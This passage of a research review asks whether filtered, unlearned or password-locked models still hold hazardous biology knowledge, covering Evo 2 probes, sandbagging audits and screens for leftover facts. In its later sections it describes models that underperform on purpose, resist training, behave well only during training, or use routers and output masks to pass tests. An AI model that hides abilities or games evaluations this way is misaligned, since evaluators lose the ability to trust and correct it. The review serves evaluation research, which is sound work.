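The comparison with ESM 2 is uneven because the researchers trained Evo 2's probe on 5,600 measured mutations from the same experiments that supplied the test, while ESM 2 received no measurements. LLaMA, a chat model, is a more informative comparison because its probe was trained on the same measurements. Evo 2's probe did 52.8% better than LLaMA's, so LLaMA's must have scored about 0.10, almost two thirds of Evo 2's result.

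### What further training brought back

Evo 2's own probabilities became more useful when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned it on viral sequences. After 2,000 training steps, the average rank correlation for mutations had risen from 0.034 to 0.164, close to ESM 2's. The fine-tuning data contained what the filter had removed, as did the biology papers in *Deep Ignorance*, so the rise doesn't show whether the model recovered knowledge or learned it for the first time.

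Wei and colleagues ran a more useful test on groups of viruses that they held out of the fine-tuning. Biologists group related species into a genus and related genera into a family. The team fine-tuned the model on all but one species of a genus and measured its perplexity on the missing species. In both genera they tried, perplexity fell within 50 steps to the model's level on harmless DNA it had seen in pretraining. They then repeated the test with a whole genus missing from a family. In one family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity on the missing genus by only about 20%. In the other, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

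Species in one genus have very similar genomes, which can easily explain the quick transfer between them without hidden knowledge. The weak transfer between genera is evidence that there was little to recover. If a common mechanism had been suppressing Evo 2's knowledge of these viruses, training on one genus should have helped with the next, as retraining Deeb and Roger's unlearned models on some facts brought back others. But no one has run the same test on a genome model that learned these viruses and then unlearned them, so we don't know how strong the transfer would be in that case.

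Black and colleagues ran a test close to unrelated fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one version of Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect people and another on bacteriophages, which were already in the model's original training data. They measured how well each version identified mutations that help the virus behind Covid-19 escape antibodies, with a score of 0.5 equivalent to guessing. None of the versions had trained on that virus.

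| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on 12 held-out viruses | Score on escape mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.83 | about 0.5 |
| Trained on bacteriophages | 3.73 | about 0.5 |
| Trained on viruses that infect people | 3.55 | 0.59 |

Training on bacteriophages barely improved either measure, just as training on WikiText did not help the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance*. This is consistent with the model never having learned about the excluded viruses. The last version did somewhat better, but with only 12 test viruses, the difference in perplexity between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant. A specialized program scored 0.8 on the escape mutations.

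### Three explanations for the probe readings

Evo 2's outputs and its response to fine-tuning both suggest that it did not learn the viral sequences filtered from its training data, but the probes suggest that it learned something about them. Some viral sequences may have leaked through the filter, the model may have generalized from the genomes left in its training data, or the probe may have learned the pattern from its own training labels.

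Viral sequences can leak into the training data even if the developers removed every viral genome, because some viruses copy themselves into their host's DNA, and the genomes of animals and plants still contain the remains of ancient infections. In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 66 genome models by training small classifiers on their activations. AIDO.DNA-7B did well at sorting viruses into their biological groups, although they list it as having no viruses in its training data. They suggest that viral remains in host genomes explain this result, but they did not test the idea by removing the remains and retraining the model. The explanation is also less convincing for influenza, which doesn't normally insert itself into its host's DNA, than for a virus such as HIV, which does.

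A model could learn to recognize damaging mutations in viral proteins from permitted genomes alone, without any leak, much as GPT-3.5 worked out the name of a city from distances in *Connecting the Dots*. All organisms build proteins from the same components and use nearly the same genetic code, and viruses rely on their hosts' machinery to make theirs. A mutation that prevents a protein from folding harms a virus for the same reasons it harms a bacterium. But if Evo 2 could recognize damaging mutations well in general, the probabilities it assigns to viral proteins should reflect this. The correlation of 0.034 suggests that they hardly do, unless the unfamiliar sequences hide the effect.

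The probe may also succeed mostly because of the labels it was trained on. Closely related influenza strains tend to have similar genomes and may have similar virulence. If the 37 training strains include relatives of the 332 test strains, the probe only has to match test strains to similar training strains. Almost any systematic representation of the sequences, including LLaMA's, would be enough for that.

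Results from Ye and colleagues show that a classifier can learn to do well on virus tasks from labeled examples, without any prior knowledge of viruses. In one test, classifiers had to sort viruses whose genera were missing from the training examples. On a scale from 0 to 100 that gives every group equal weight, the largest version of Evo 2 scored 58.5, while a small network with no pretraining, trained only on the labeled examples, scored 66.1. The second test was to predict what kind of organism a virus infects. Evo 2 scored 81.3, the small network 84.4, and a standard program that looks for similar sequences in a database 92.5. Labels don't always suffice, though, since another network with no pretraining did much worse than Evo 2 on both tasks.

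The probe could also rely on something as simple as the proportions of the four letters. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) found that the probabilities a small, 1-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 gives to artificial test sequences depend almost entirely on how many of the letters are A or T, with a correlation of 0.961. That result concerns the model's outputs, not its hidden layers, but activations usually reflect such basic properties too.

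Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on almost 94,000 influenza sequences. Its perplexity on influenza dropped sharply within 100 steps, but the best correlation for virulence rose by only about 5%. Results from the mutation probe also hardly changed after fine-tuning on viruses. The researchers take the steady mutation results as a sign that the knowledge was in the hidden layers from the start. An equally natural conclusion is that the probe results have little to do with how much the model knows about viruses, since teaching it a great deal about them made almost no difference.

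### The control that would separate them

LLaMA is a weak baseline because it differs from Evo 2 in almost everything, including how it divides a DNA sequence into tokens. A better baseline would be a copy of Evo 2 with random weights, which would have the same architecture but could not have learned anything. Making one takes almost no effort. In Rupa and Andy's experiments, an untrained copy of a language model produced more than half of the apparent evidence of memorization.

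An untrained copy can't distinguish a leak from generalization, because both happen through training. To tell them apart, researchers would need a version of Evo 2 trained on the same genomes with the viral remains also removed. The table shows what the virulence probe should find in each model if only one explanation is true.

| Explanation | Untrained copy | Copy trained without viral remains |
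|---|---|---|
| The probe learned from its labels | about 0.46 | about 0.46 |
| Viral sequences leaked into the training data | well below 0.46 | well below 0.46 |
| The model generalized from permitted genomes | well below 0.46 | about 0.46 |

More than one explanation is probably partly right, and the differences between the models would then show how much each contributes. A third copy, pretrained with the excluded viruses restored, would show how high the reading goes without the exclusion. Retraining a model with 7 billion parameters is expensive, but smaller versions might be enough. Anyone can also test for the leak directly by searching the public training data for sequences that resemble influenza genes.

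Putting each lineage entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set would also help, because the probe could not then succeed by recognizing close relatives of its training strains. Wei and colleagues chose their 37 training strains to cover the range of virulence and did not report keeping related strains together.

In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) took this kind of care with bacteria, which were included in Evo 2's training data. To train a probe for virulence genes, they paired each one with an ordinary gene from the same species, of similar length and with similar proportions of the four DNA letters. They tested the probe only on species absent from the probe's training set. It ranked a virulence gene above an ordinary one 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Differences in species, gene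 length or letter proportions can't easily explain that result. It still doesn't show how much the probe's performance depends on Evo 2's pretraining, because this study didn't include an untrained copy of the model either.

### Had Evo 2 "likely acquired" the knowledge?

Wei and colleagues conclude from the comparison with LLaMA that Evo 2 has "likely acquired harmful knowledge in the latent space during pre-training", despite the filter. The comparison is weak evidence for this claim about the model's history. It shows that virulence can be predicted better from Evo 2's activations than from a chat model's, which one would expect of any model that had learned to read DNA, whether or not it had learned anything about viruses.

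Wei and colleagues respond to other researchers' warning that differences between parts of the genome can inflate a model's apparent skill at telling harmful mutations from harmless ones. They reply that their test is different because the probe predicts a continuous quantity for a whole viral genome and succeeds on strains it has not seen. This doesn't rule out the shortcut through related strains. If the members of a lineage have similar lethal doses, a probe that recognizes the lineage will predict those doses fairly well, even for new members.

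They also argue that the ability to generalize from a few examples makes the model a concern. This is reasonable for someone assessing misuse, who doesn't care whether a useful prediction comes from a leak, from generalization or from labels. But the assessor then has to compare the model's contribution with what the same labels would give without it, and in *ViroBench* a small network without pretraining did better than Evo 2.

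The paper's abstract is worded more carefully. It says that signals of this kind "may already reside" in the model, which the evidence supports. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary for general readers by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, makes a stronger claim. It says that the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone", but adds that the model's predictions are too modest and unreliable to be easily turned into a weapon. An evaluator who read only the first statement could accuse the developers of failing to filter their data, even though the probe readings are compatible with a filter that worked perfectly.

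### The missing comparison for language models

Neither case provides the false-alarm rate that an evaluator needs. The OLMo 2 study had no version of the model trained on the later events. Researchers have fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses, but there is no matching version whose pretraining included them. Neither study tested an unlearned version. The unfiltered, filtered and circuit-broken language models that O'Brien and colleagues made would allow both missing comparisons, but no published study seems to have applied linear probes or the logit lens to them.

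The experiment would take relatively little compute, since it requires no new pretraining. Researchers could train the same kind of probe on each model's activations for the WMDP biology questions and test it on questions that can't be answered from the options alone. The filtered model's score would show how well a probe can do using exam technique, the biology that the filter allowed and the few documents that it missed. Only a score above that level would count as evidence that another model had learned the removed material.

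The circuit-broken models might well score lower than the filtered ones, as they did on ordinary multiple-choice questions, because circuit breaking disrupts the activations that the probe reads. To check for this, the researchers could fine-tune all the models on WikiText and then train new probes. The filtered models' scores should stay about the same. If the circuit-broken models' scores rose well above them, the disruption would have caused the first low scores, and the new probes would have found the knowledge once the disruption wore off.

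## Models trained to hide an ability on purpose

Most of the tests so far detect either a disturbance that unlearning causes or the knowledge that returns when that disturbance wears off. A model trained to hide an ability may show no disturbance. It can process a passage about viruses normally, write fluent prose about it, and still give wrong answers. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging".

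A model trained to hide an ability is the hardest case for an evaluator who can only ask questions. If it gives the same answers as a filtered model, a longer test can't tell the two apart. A below-chance score might expose a model that avoids right answers, but not one that imitates a less knowledgeable model. Even a model that hides its knowledge crudely may not score below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct option.

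To find out which tests work on such models, researchers need to know which models are hiding an ability. In the two main experiments, they trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password or similar trigger. The researchers can use the trigger to confirm that the ability is still there, while the evaluator has to test the model without the trigger.

### How few demonstrations bring an ability back

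*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) examined how much fine-tuning it takes to recover a locked ability without the password. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the four main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in programs, and answering MMLU questions. Each training example was a demonstration, meaning a problem with a good answer.

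On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that long answers give the model more to learn from and are harder to memorize.

The MMLU result complicates evaluation with WMDP, because training on that many multiple-choice questions can also improve exam technique. Asking the model to write out its reasoning might reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

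Training on 512 demonstrations from one locked subject usually recovered about as much of the hidden ability as training on demonstrations from all of them, though results varied on MMLU. Deeb and Roger's approach of training on some facts and testing on others could therefore work on deliberately hidden knowledge too.

Demonstrations written by a weaker model worked less well. The locked models did better than that weaker model but often fell far short of their performance with the password. This could be a serious limit for hazardous subjects, where few people can write expert answers. The 2026 paper *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that weak supervisors can still recover hidden ability reliably by combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers. But according to the abstract, as listed by the research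 fellowship program MATS, a model that can tell training from ordinary use can perform well during training and underperform again afterwards. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), some models resisted reinforcement learning on WMDP questions while performing normally on other tasks.

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small models that had hidden an ability from the start of training, instead of learning to hide it later. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations, but the ability still came back.

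In all these experiments, the researchers knew the ability was there and measured how much of it returned. An evaluator who sees a score rise has to decide whether the model was hiding anything.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested this decision. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed and three benign ones. The other team, the auditors, had to estimate how likely each model was to be underperforming and say on which tests. They had the models' weights and could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model they knew to be benign.

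The five tests covered reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), programming, computer-security puzzles, difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) and tic-tac-toe. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. The last two columns show how likely the auditors thought each model was to be underperforming.

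| Model | What it was | First phase | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on several tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on security puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The percentages probably overstate the auditors' confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for every underperforming model and at most 50% for every benign one. Five models and one team are too few to estimate an error rate.

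Of the models in the game, Yew was the most like one that never learned hazardous knowledge. It was a copy of the small reference model with 300 extra layers that did nothing, so it was as weak as it looked. The auditors expected more from a model with 73 billion parameters and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. An evaluator who expects a large model to know virology could similarly misjudge one whose training data was filtered to exclude it.

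The auditors also added 16 different texts to the prompts, including psalms and instructions to do badly. They reasoned that these would not help a benign model, so an improvement would suggest hidden ability. But benign models improved too, and a later analysis found no significant difference between cases with and without underperformance. Asking models directly is no more reliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary Llama models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, and the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to six of them falsely indicated that it was sandbagging.

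Probes trained to detect deception did better and gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed on Oak, and the auditors did not rely on them. A later experiment supports that caution. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained to separate an underperforming model from its original version flagged about 99% of examples from models with harmless fine-tuning.

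### When benign models improve too

In the second phase, the auditors fine-tuned a model on one demonstration from a test, then ran the whole test again. For the demonstration, they chose a question that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, consistently answered correctly and the suspect model consistently got wrong. They hoped one example would reveal hidden ability without teaching a benign model much. They ran out of time before training Yew, and their estimate for it stayed at 95%.

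The table gives scores before and after this training, including runs the researchers completed after the game, such as Yew's. Only Cedar was underperforming on these two tests.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 37% → 54% | 75% → 92% |
| Oak | 49% → 54% | 80% → 87% |
| Baobab | 55% → 65% | 92% → 92% |
| Maple | 49% → 54% | 91% → 91% |
| Yew | 26% → 35% | 63% → 69% |
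| Reference model | 30% → 36% | 61% → 71% |

Cedar improved most on both tests, but every benign model also improved on the science questions. Baobab, one of the benign models, gained 10 points on them, which kept the auditors convinced that it was hiding something. Cedar scored 45% on the same questions when given its password, so it had been hiding only about 8 points, less than Baobab gained. Training brought out those 8 points and added another 9.

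The gains from fine-tuning are uncertain. Yew and the reference model perform the same computation before fine-tuning, yet on the programming test Yew stayed at 40% while the reference model rose from 39% to 47%. Differences in training settings and chance can therefore make gains differ by eight points. The auditors also kept whichever stage of training gave the best score, which makes a rise more likely.

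With tic-tac-toe excluded, a cutoff of 15 points would have caught both underperforming models and cleared the benign ones, but the researchers could find it only because they already knew which models were underperforming. The cutoff fails badly on tic-tac-toe, where Baobab rose from 28% to 98% and Maple from 5% to 59%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration, which is new learning rather than recovery of a hidden ability.

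The gains on science questions need another explanation, because one worked answer can't teach the facts for a whole test. The benign models probably learned to make better use of what they knew, for instance by reasoning more carefully. Taylor and Bloom acknowledge in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a password-locked model is "not structurally different" from a benign model that hasn't shown its best. In both cases, a change of circumstances improves performance. They also suggest that training may have removed a quirk that was lowering a benign model's performance.

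To judge whether a model ever learned hazardous knowledge, it is more important to know whether the gain required knowledge of the subject than whether the model underperformed on purpose. Neither experiment included a filtered model. Such a model might gain less than Baobab did, since better reasoning can't supply a specialist fact it never learned. But it could still gain several points on multiple-choice questions from better exam technique. Running the same training on a filtered Deep Ignorance model would show how many points it gains this way.

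Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible underperformance before testing, instead of trying to detect it. This makes sense for someone who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, and it worked on both underperforming models. But an evaluator can't tell from it where the recovered performance came from.

### Hiding only one subject

Fine-tuning on unrelated text was the clearest way to distinguish filtered models from circuit-broken ones, but it may not work on a model that hides a single subject. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one reasoning puzzle, its reasoning score rose by seven points but its score on security puzzles did not improve. One demonstration of a security puzzle raised the security score from 28% to 64%.

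By contrast, Cedar, which underperformed more broadly, gained 17 points on the security puzzles and 41 points on tic-tac-toe after training on a science question. But improvement across subjects doesn't prove that a model is hiding an ability either, because the benign reference model gained about 10 points on reasoning after training on a programming problem, as much as it gained from training on reasoning.

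A model trained to hide only virology could therefore keep a flat virology score during unrelated training, just as a filtered model does. Oak was trained on only one example at a time, and longer training on varied text might have had more effect. Still, a flat score is better evidence against the fragile kinds of unlearning than against deliberate hiding. To rule out hiding, the evaluator would also have to train the model on the suspected subject, where false alarms are harder to avoid.

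Two other general methods did not solve the problem. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests raised no model's score and lowered many. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes improved performance. The best score with noise averaged about 9% above the starting score on tasks where models underperformed and about 4% above it on tasks where they performed well, but the results varied too much to classify individual models.

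### Restricting the training

False alarms arise partly because fine-tuning can teach a model as well as reveal what it already has. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried to limit the teaching by letting training change only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the adjustable weights. They divided the resulting score by the score after training all of them:

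recovered share = score with a fraction trained / score with all trained

Training a model to show a hidden behavior should require adjusting fewer weights than teaching it a new one. One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the weights trained, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behavior and 0.00 for two behaviors that an extensive search had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. With all the weights trained, the difference disappeared.

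This method can compare subjects within one model, so an evaluator may not need a second model. But the right fraction of weights to train varies, and an evaluator who tries only one fraction may miss a hidden behavior. In a set of five models with different hidden behaviors, training 5% of the weights brought out four of the behaviors but not the fifth, which was leaving tasks unfinished.

Kane and colleagues tested behaviors that any of the models could learn, rather than facts that some models lacked. The method might work even better for facts, since a model with few adjustable weights can store fewer new facts. Researchers could check this by training password-locked and filtered models on some virology questions and testing them on others.

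### Reading which answer the model recognizes

An evaluator can also look for a hidden answer without training the model. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) borrows an idea from police interviews, in which a suspect may react more strongly to a true detail of the crime than to invented ones. The method records a model's activations at the end of each answer option and finds the average difference between correct and incorrect options on questions the model is known to answer correctly. On a new question, it treats the option that lies furthest in the direction of that difference as the one the model recognizes.

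Dingeto told eight models to answer contrary to what they knew. The method identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models didn't know. On other researchers' password-locked model, a related score ranked a hidden answer above an unknown one 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cues from the model's outputs alone reached 85%, so reading the activations added little. Calculating the score also required a version of the model from before it learned to hide anything.

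The 28% to 40% baseline comes from questions that the same models couldn't answer, not from a model that never learned the subject. Readings fell to about this baseline after unlearning with RMU or NPO. Dingeto counts that as removal because no prompt brings the answers back, but accepts that fine-tuning can recover some of them. A low reading therefore can't be used to distinguish an unlearned model from one trained on filtered data. Dingeto acknowledges that a model trained to evade the method could also produce a low reading.

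## Invented facts and a comparison model that never saw them

Many of the tests so far lack a matched model that never had the knowledge, so it is hard to say how such a model would have scored. Invented facts make this comparison practical, because no existing model can have been trained on them and researchers control exactly which new models are.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, used nine small public models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, from five families (Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo 2). They ran each model with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. For each of the 45 combinations of model and seed, they trained the model further on Wikipedia text mixed with eight invented facts, each in three phrasings. The model would later have to unlearn four of these, the target facts, and keep the other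 four.

The never-taught reference is the base model, the version from before this training, given the same training without the four target facts. The training also includes four facts to be kept, because otherwise restoring the base model would remove the target facts perfectly. Restoring it now removes the kept facts too, which the reference was trained on.

Yang and Yeung then applied several unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, at various strengths to produce 820 altered models. Researchers usually judge such models by how closely they match a never-taught reference model on the phrasings used in training. The altered models that did well by this standard still retained much of the target knowledge. On new phrasings of the target facts, their loss was on average 2.82 lower than the never-taught model's. Each point of loss is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, so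 the correct answers were about 17 times as probable as in the never-taught model.

### Ranking the facts

To find leftover knowledge without using the reference, Yang and Yeung designed a screening test. It needs a second set of invented facts of the same type, which nobody taught to any model. The test has four steps:

1. Write fresh phrasings of the target facts and the comparison facts.
2. Measure the suspect model's loss on each fact, averaged over the phrasings.
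3. Subtract the base model's loss on the same fact.
4. Put all the differences in order and check whether the target facts cluster at the low end.

Suppose the base model has a loss of 9 on a target fact and 8 on a comparison fact, and the suspect model has losses of 6 and 8.5. The suspect model's loss is 3 lower than the base model's on the target fact and 0.5 higher on the comparison fact, which suggests that it learned the target fact and still retains some of it.

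Subtracting the base model's loss matters because some invented sentences are easier to predict than others by chance. Using the same suspect model for both sets helps distinguish forgetting from general damage caused by unlearning, since such damage should raise the model's loss on the comparison facts as well.

The number of facts limits how strong the evidence can be. If the model knows nothing about either set, any four of the 20 facts are equally likely to have the lowest differences. With four target facts and 16 comparison facts, the number of possible groups of four is

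C(20, 4) = 4,845.

The most extreme result, with all four target facts at the bottom, has a probability of 1/4,845 by chance, so that is the smallest p-value the test can produce. With only four comparison facts, the smallest p-value would be 1/70, because C(8, 4) = 70.

A p-value of 1/70 would meet the usual threshold of 1/20 if only one model were tested. But Yang and Yeung tested 16 or 20 altered models in each combination, and the more models they tested, the more likely some were to fail by chance. Their correction for this requires the smallest p-value among 20 models to be at most 0.05/20, or 1/400. With four comparison facts, the test could not have rejected any of the models, however well they remembered the target facts, and it rejected none of the 820. With 16 comparison facts, it rejected 498.

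Adding comparison facts takes almost no work, since the researchers only have to run the models on them. Eight would have been enough here, because there are C(12, 4) = 495 ways to choose 4 facts from 12. Adding target facts would have changed what the models learned, and therefore the experiment.

For an outside evaluator, the number of facts is a smaller problem than finding a base model and suitable comparison facts. The screen needs a base model trained on everything except the target subject, and a company that trains a model from scratch on all its text has no such version. An unrelated model could take its place, but the differences in loss would then also reflect every other difference between the two models. The evaluator also needs comparison facts that are absent from every model's training data but otherwise resemble the target facts. Anyone can invent such facts about imaginary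 people, but a model trained on general biology may assign a lower probability to invented virology than to real virology. Recent discoveries are also absent from the training data, but the OLMo 2 experiments showed that questions about recent events differ from older ones in other ways too.

### Results on models with known histories

Yang and Yeung checked the screen on models whose contents they already knew, using phrasings they had reserved for this check and used only once. Two of these models were disguised versions of the taught model that still contained all the target facts.

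| Model | Knows the target facts | Passed the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Taught model | yes | 0 of 45 |
| Never-taught reference | no | 44 of 45 |
| Taught model with a router | yes, but hides them | 10 of 45 |
| Taught model with an output mask | yes, but hides them | 28 of 45 |

The first two results are very good, and an earlier check with different phrasings gave almost the same figure for the reference, 43 of 45. But the ordinary taught model does not hide what it learned, and the disguised models are closer to what an evaluator should worry about.

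The router sends any text that names a target subject to the base model and everything else to the taught model. The base model never learned the target facts, so the screen should find nothing in the router's answers about them. The screen still rejected the router in 35 of 45 cases, because it detected a mismatch between the two models rather than hidden knowledge. The taught model handled the comparison questions, and its loss on them had shifted slightly during training, while the router's loss on the target facts was the same as the base model's. A router that also sent the comparison questions to the base model would avoid this mismatch.

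The output mask subtracts 10 from the score of each token in a correct target answer before the model turns its scores into probabilities. This divides the odds of that token by about 22,000 and leaves the weights unchanged. The screen flags a model only when its loss is too low, so it misses a model that seems more ignorant than it should be.

Yang and Yeung therefore also checked whether the model's loss on the target facts was close to the reference's. This caught most of the masked models, but in 12 of the 45 combinations the mask passed every question-only check. The penalty was 10 in every combination, and in those 12 it happened to put the loss near the reference's. A developer who adjusted the penalty for each model could probably pass more often. The added check also requires the never-taught reference, which the screen was designed to do without.

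Passing the screen is weak evidence even when nobody is trying to cheat. Of the 322 altered models that passed, only 28% were close enough to the never-taught level to count as equivalent. The rest had shown no significant signs of knowledge, but some of them had forgotten too much.

### Why more questions don't solve the problem

Suppose an evaluator has a fixed list of a million questions. Someone could build a model that answers the questions on the list as a never-taught model would and all other questions as a taught model would. Any score the evaluator calculates from its answers will be the same as the never-taught model's, so a test that passes the never-taught model must also pass this one. A longer list only means that the model has to imitate the never-taught model on more questions.

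Yang and Yeung sketch this argument but don't prove it formally. It applies to evaluators who can only ask questions and who can't rule out any kind of model. An evaluator who knows that the developer used one of a few standard unlearning methods can rule out a model built to match a list of questions. An evaluator with the weights might find the mask directly, and Yang and Yeung expect fine-tuning to expose it too.

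Keeping the questions secret helps somewhat. If 1% of the questions an evaluator might ask would bring out the knowledge, 300 random questions will all miss it only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But if the model answers only after a password of ten random letters, there are about 140 trillion passwords to try. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which researchers planted a secret that a model produced in response to a trigger. After unlearning, the secret appeared forgotten on a standard memorization check, but the model still produced it every time it was given the trigger.

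An evaluator may need a great many questions even if the developer is honest. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) examines how to tell an unlearned classifier from a retrained one by its answers alone. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the average difference between the two models' predictions, so if the difference is half as large, the evaluator needs twice as many questions. If the forgotten data contain fewer examples than the number of questions needed, even asking about all of them won't reliably distinguish the models.

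### Two never-taught models don't agree exactly

Checking whether a model is close to the reference requires an estimate of how close two never-taught models are to each other. Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference three times for one model in each family. None of these versions was trained on the target facts, but their losses on the same fact differed, partly because small rounding differences make it impossible to repeat training exactly.

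This retraining noise, measured as the gap that 90% of the differences stay below, ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 across model families, with a median of 0.93. A gap of 0.93 means that one model that never saw a fact gives the answer about 2.5 times the probability that another such model does, and a gap of 2.92 means about 18 times. In Qwen, the noisiest family, two models that never saw a fact can therefore differ on it by as much as the average gap that exposed leftover knowledge in the altered models. An evaluator with only one reference model and a handful of facts could easily mistake this noise for knowledge.

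Noise also makes it easier for a model to pass. Yang and Yeung counted an altered model as successfully unlearned if it passed the screen and came within its family's noise level on several other measures. Only 38 of the 820 did, and 29 of those were Qwen models, where the allowed gap was widest. When they applied the smallest family's noise level to every model, only four passed. The noise levels are uncertain because each estimate comes from three versions of one model.

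Fixed limits worked even worse. The original criteria required a loss of at most 0.5 on the facts the model was supposed to keep, and set a similar limit on how far the model could end up from the taught model after relearning the target facts. The taught model, which had never undergone unlearning, failed the limit on kept facts in 41 of 45 combinations. The never-taught reference met all the requirements in only one of the 45. Evaluators should therefore first try any proposed pass mark on a model known never to have learned the material.

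The image study *Erased, but Not Gone* accounted for noise by training ten classifiers without the forgotten class and using the range of their results as its standard. It applied six measures of the models' internal features to another classifier trained without the class. Five showed nothing unusual, and the sixth was inconclusive. A result outside the range is evidence that a model differs from one that was never taught the class, but a result inside it doesn't show that the model has forgotten the class.

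Unlearning results also vary with the random seed used to train the starting model. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) trained a small Llama model on TOFU's fictional authors with five seeds, then applied unlearning to each version. For some methods, the results covered nearly the whole range from failure to success, so a study with one seed could have reported either.

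The order of training also affects unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then had them unlearn one of the datasets by the same procedure. Gradient ascent on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the average log-probability of the target replies by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last.

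Yu and colleagues also prove that two simple linear models trained in different orders move apart exponentially as the same gradient ascent runs on both, so they can't both end up close to a single retrained model. An outside evaluator doesn't know the order of training, so even a correct guess about the unlearning method wouldn't tell them how thoroughly it worked.

### Facts that a model can work out

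The comparison facts in the screen show how a model responds to facts it never learned. This works for invented facts that nothing else in the training data hints at, but it fails if a model can infer the target facts from other text in its training data.

Invented facts can make a poor test of whether a model has learned something, as TOFU shows. Its comparison model was trained on 90% of the fictional authors and never saw the other 10%. Yang and Yeung report that this model's loss on questions about the missing 10% is only about 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 for new questions that no model has seen. The answers in TOFU follow a common style, so a model trained on the other authors can predict much of each answer.

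When Yang and Yeung applied their screen to TOFU, it rejected all 16 altered models with each of three seeds. The p-values were as low as 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ because this time there were 40 target facts and 40 comparison facts. But the baseline was wrong. Even the reference model, which was never trained on the missing authors, has a loss far from 8, so the screen would presumably have rejected it too.

An evaluator without a never-taught model has to choose a properly unlearned model using whatever else can be measured, including the suspect models' losses on the target facts, the losses on comparison facts and the results of retraining. Yang and Yeung prove that no rule can always choose correctly unless those measurements determine the loss that a never-taught model would have on the target facts.

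An evaluator could get the same measurements in two situations that call for different verdicts. In the first, the permitted training text implies the target facts, and a never-taught model would have a loss of 2. In the second, nothing in the text implies them, and a never-taught model would have a loss of 8. A suspect model with a loss of 4 has forgotten enough in the first situation but retains some of the knowledge in the second. Any rule based on these measurements must give the same verdict in both, so it will be wrong in one.

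The theorem also shows that a successful rule exists if X does determine τ, but this part depends on strong assumptions. One is that the retraining results always single out a good model among those that have forgotten enough. The theorem covers only evaluators who rely on questions that no model was taught. An evaluator who can inspect the weights or knows how the developer trained the model may have other ways to decide.

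The same problem arises for a model whose developer removed virology from the training data but kept the rest of biology. The model might answer some virology questions by reasoning from general immunology or chemistry, much as Evo 2 may have generalized from the genomes in its training data. An evaluator who expected it to do as badly on virology as on arbitrary facts would wrongly conclude that the filter had failed. A comparison model trained on the same permitted text could show how poorly the filtered model should score, which questions about arbitrary facts can't do.

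Yang and Yeung suggest a way to recognize facts that a model can work out. They put the supporting evidence in the base model's prompt and calculate

estimated gap = loss of base model with evidence − loss of taught model.

If the base model can predict the fact from the evidence, the gap is small, and a never-taught model could probably have worked it out too. A test of this used invented facts that the permitted text implied to varying degrees. The estimated gap and the true gap ranked the cases in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

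Its average error was 1.7, though, larger than the retraining noise in a typical family. The estimate can therefore show that a fact is easy to infer, but it can't precisely predict the loss a never-taught model should have. An evaluator could try something similar on WMDP by giving a filtered Deep Ignorance model passages from ordinary biology textbooks. If it could then answer a question, another model's correct answer to that question would be poor evidence that the other model had read hazardous material.

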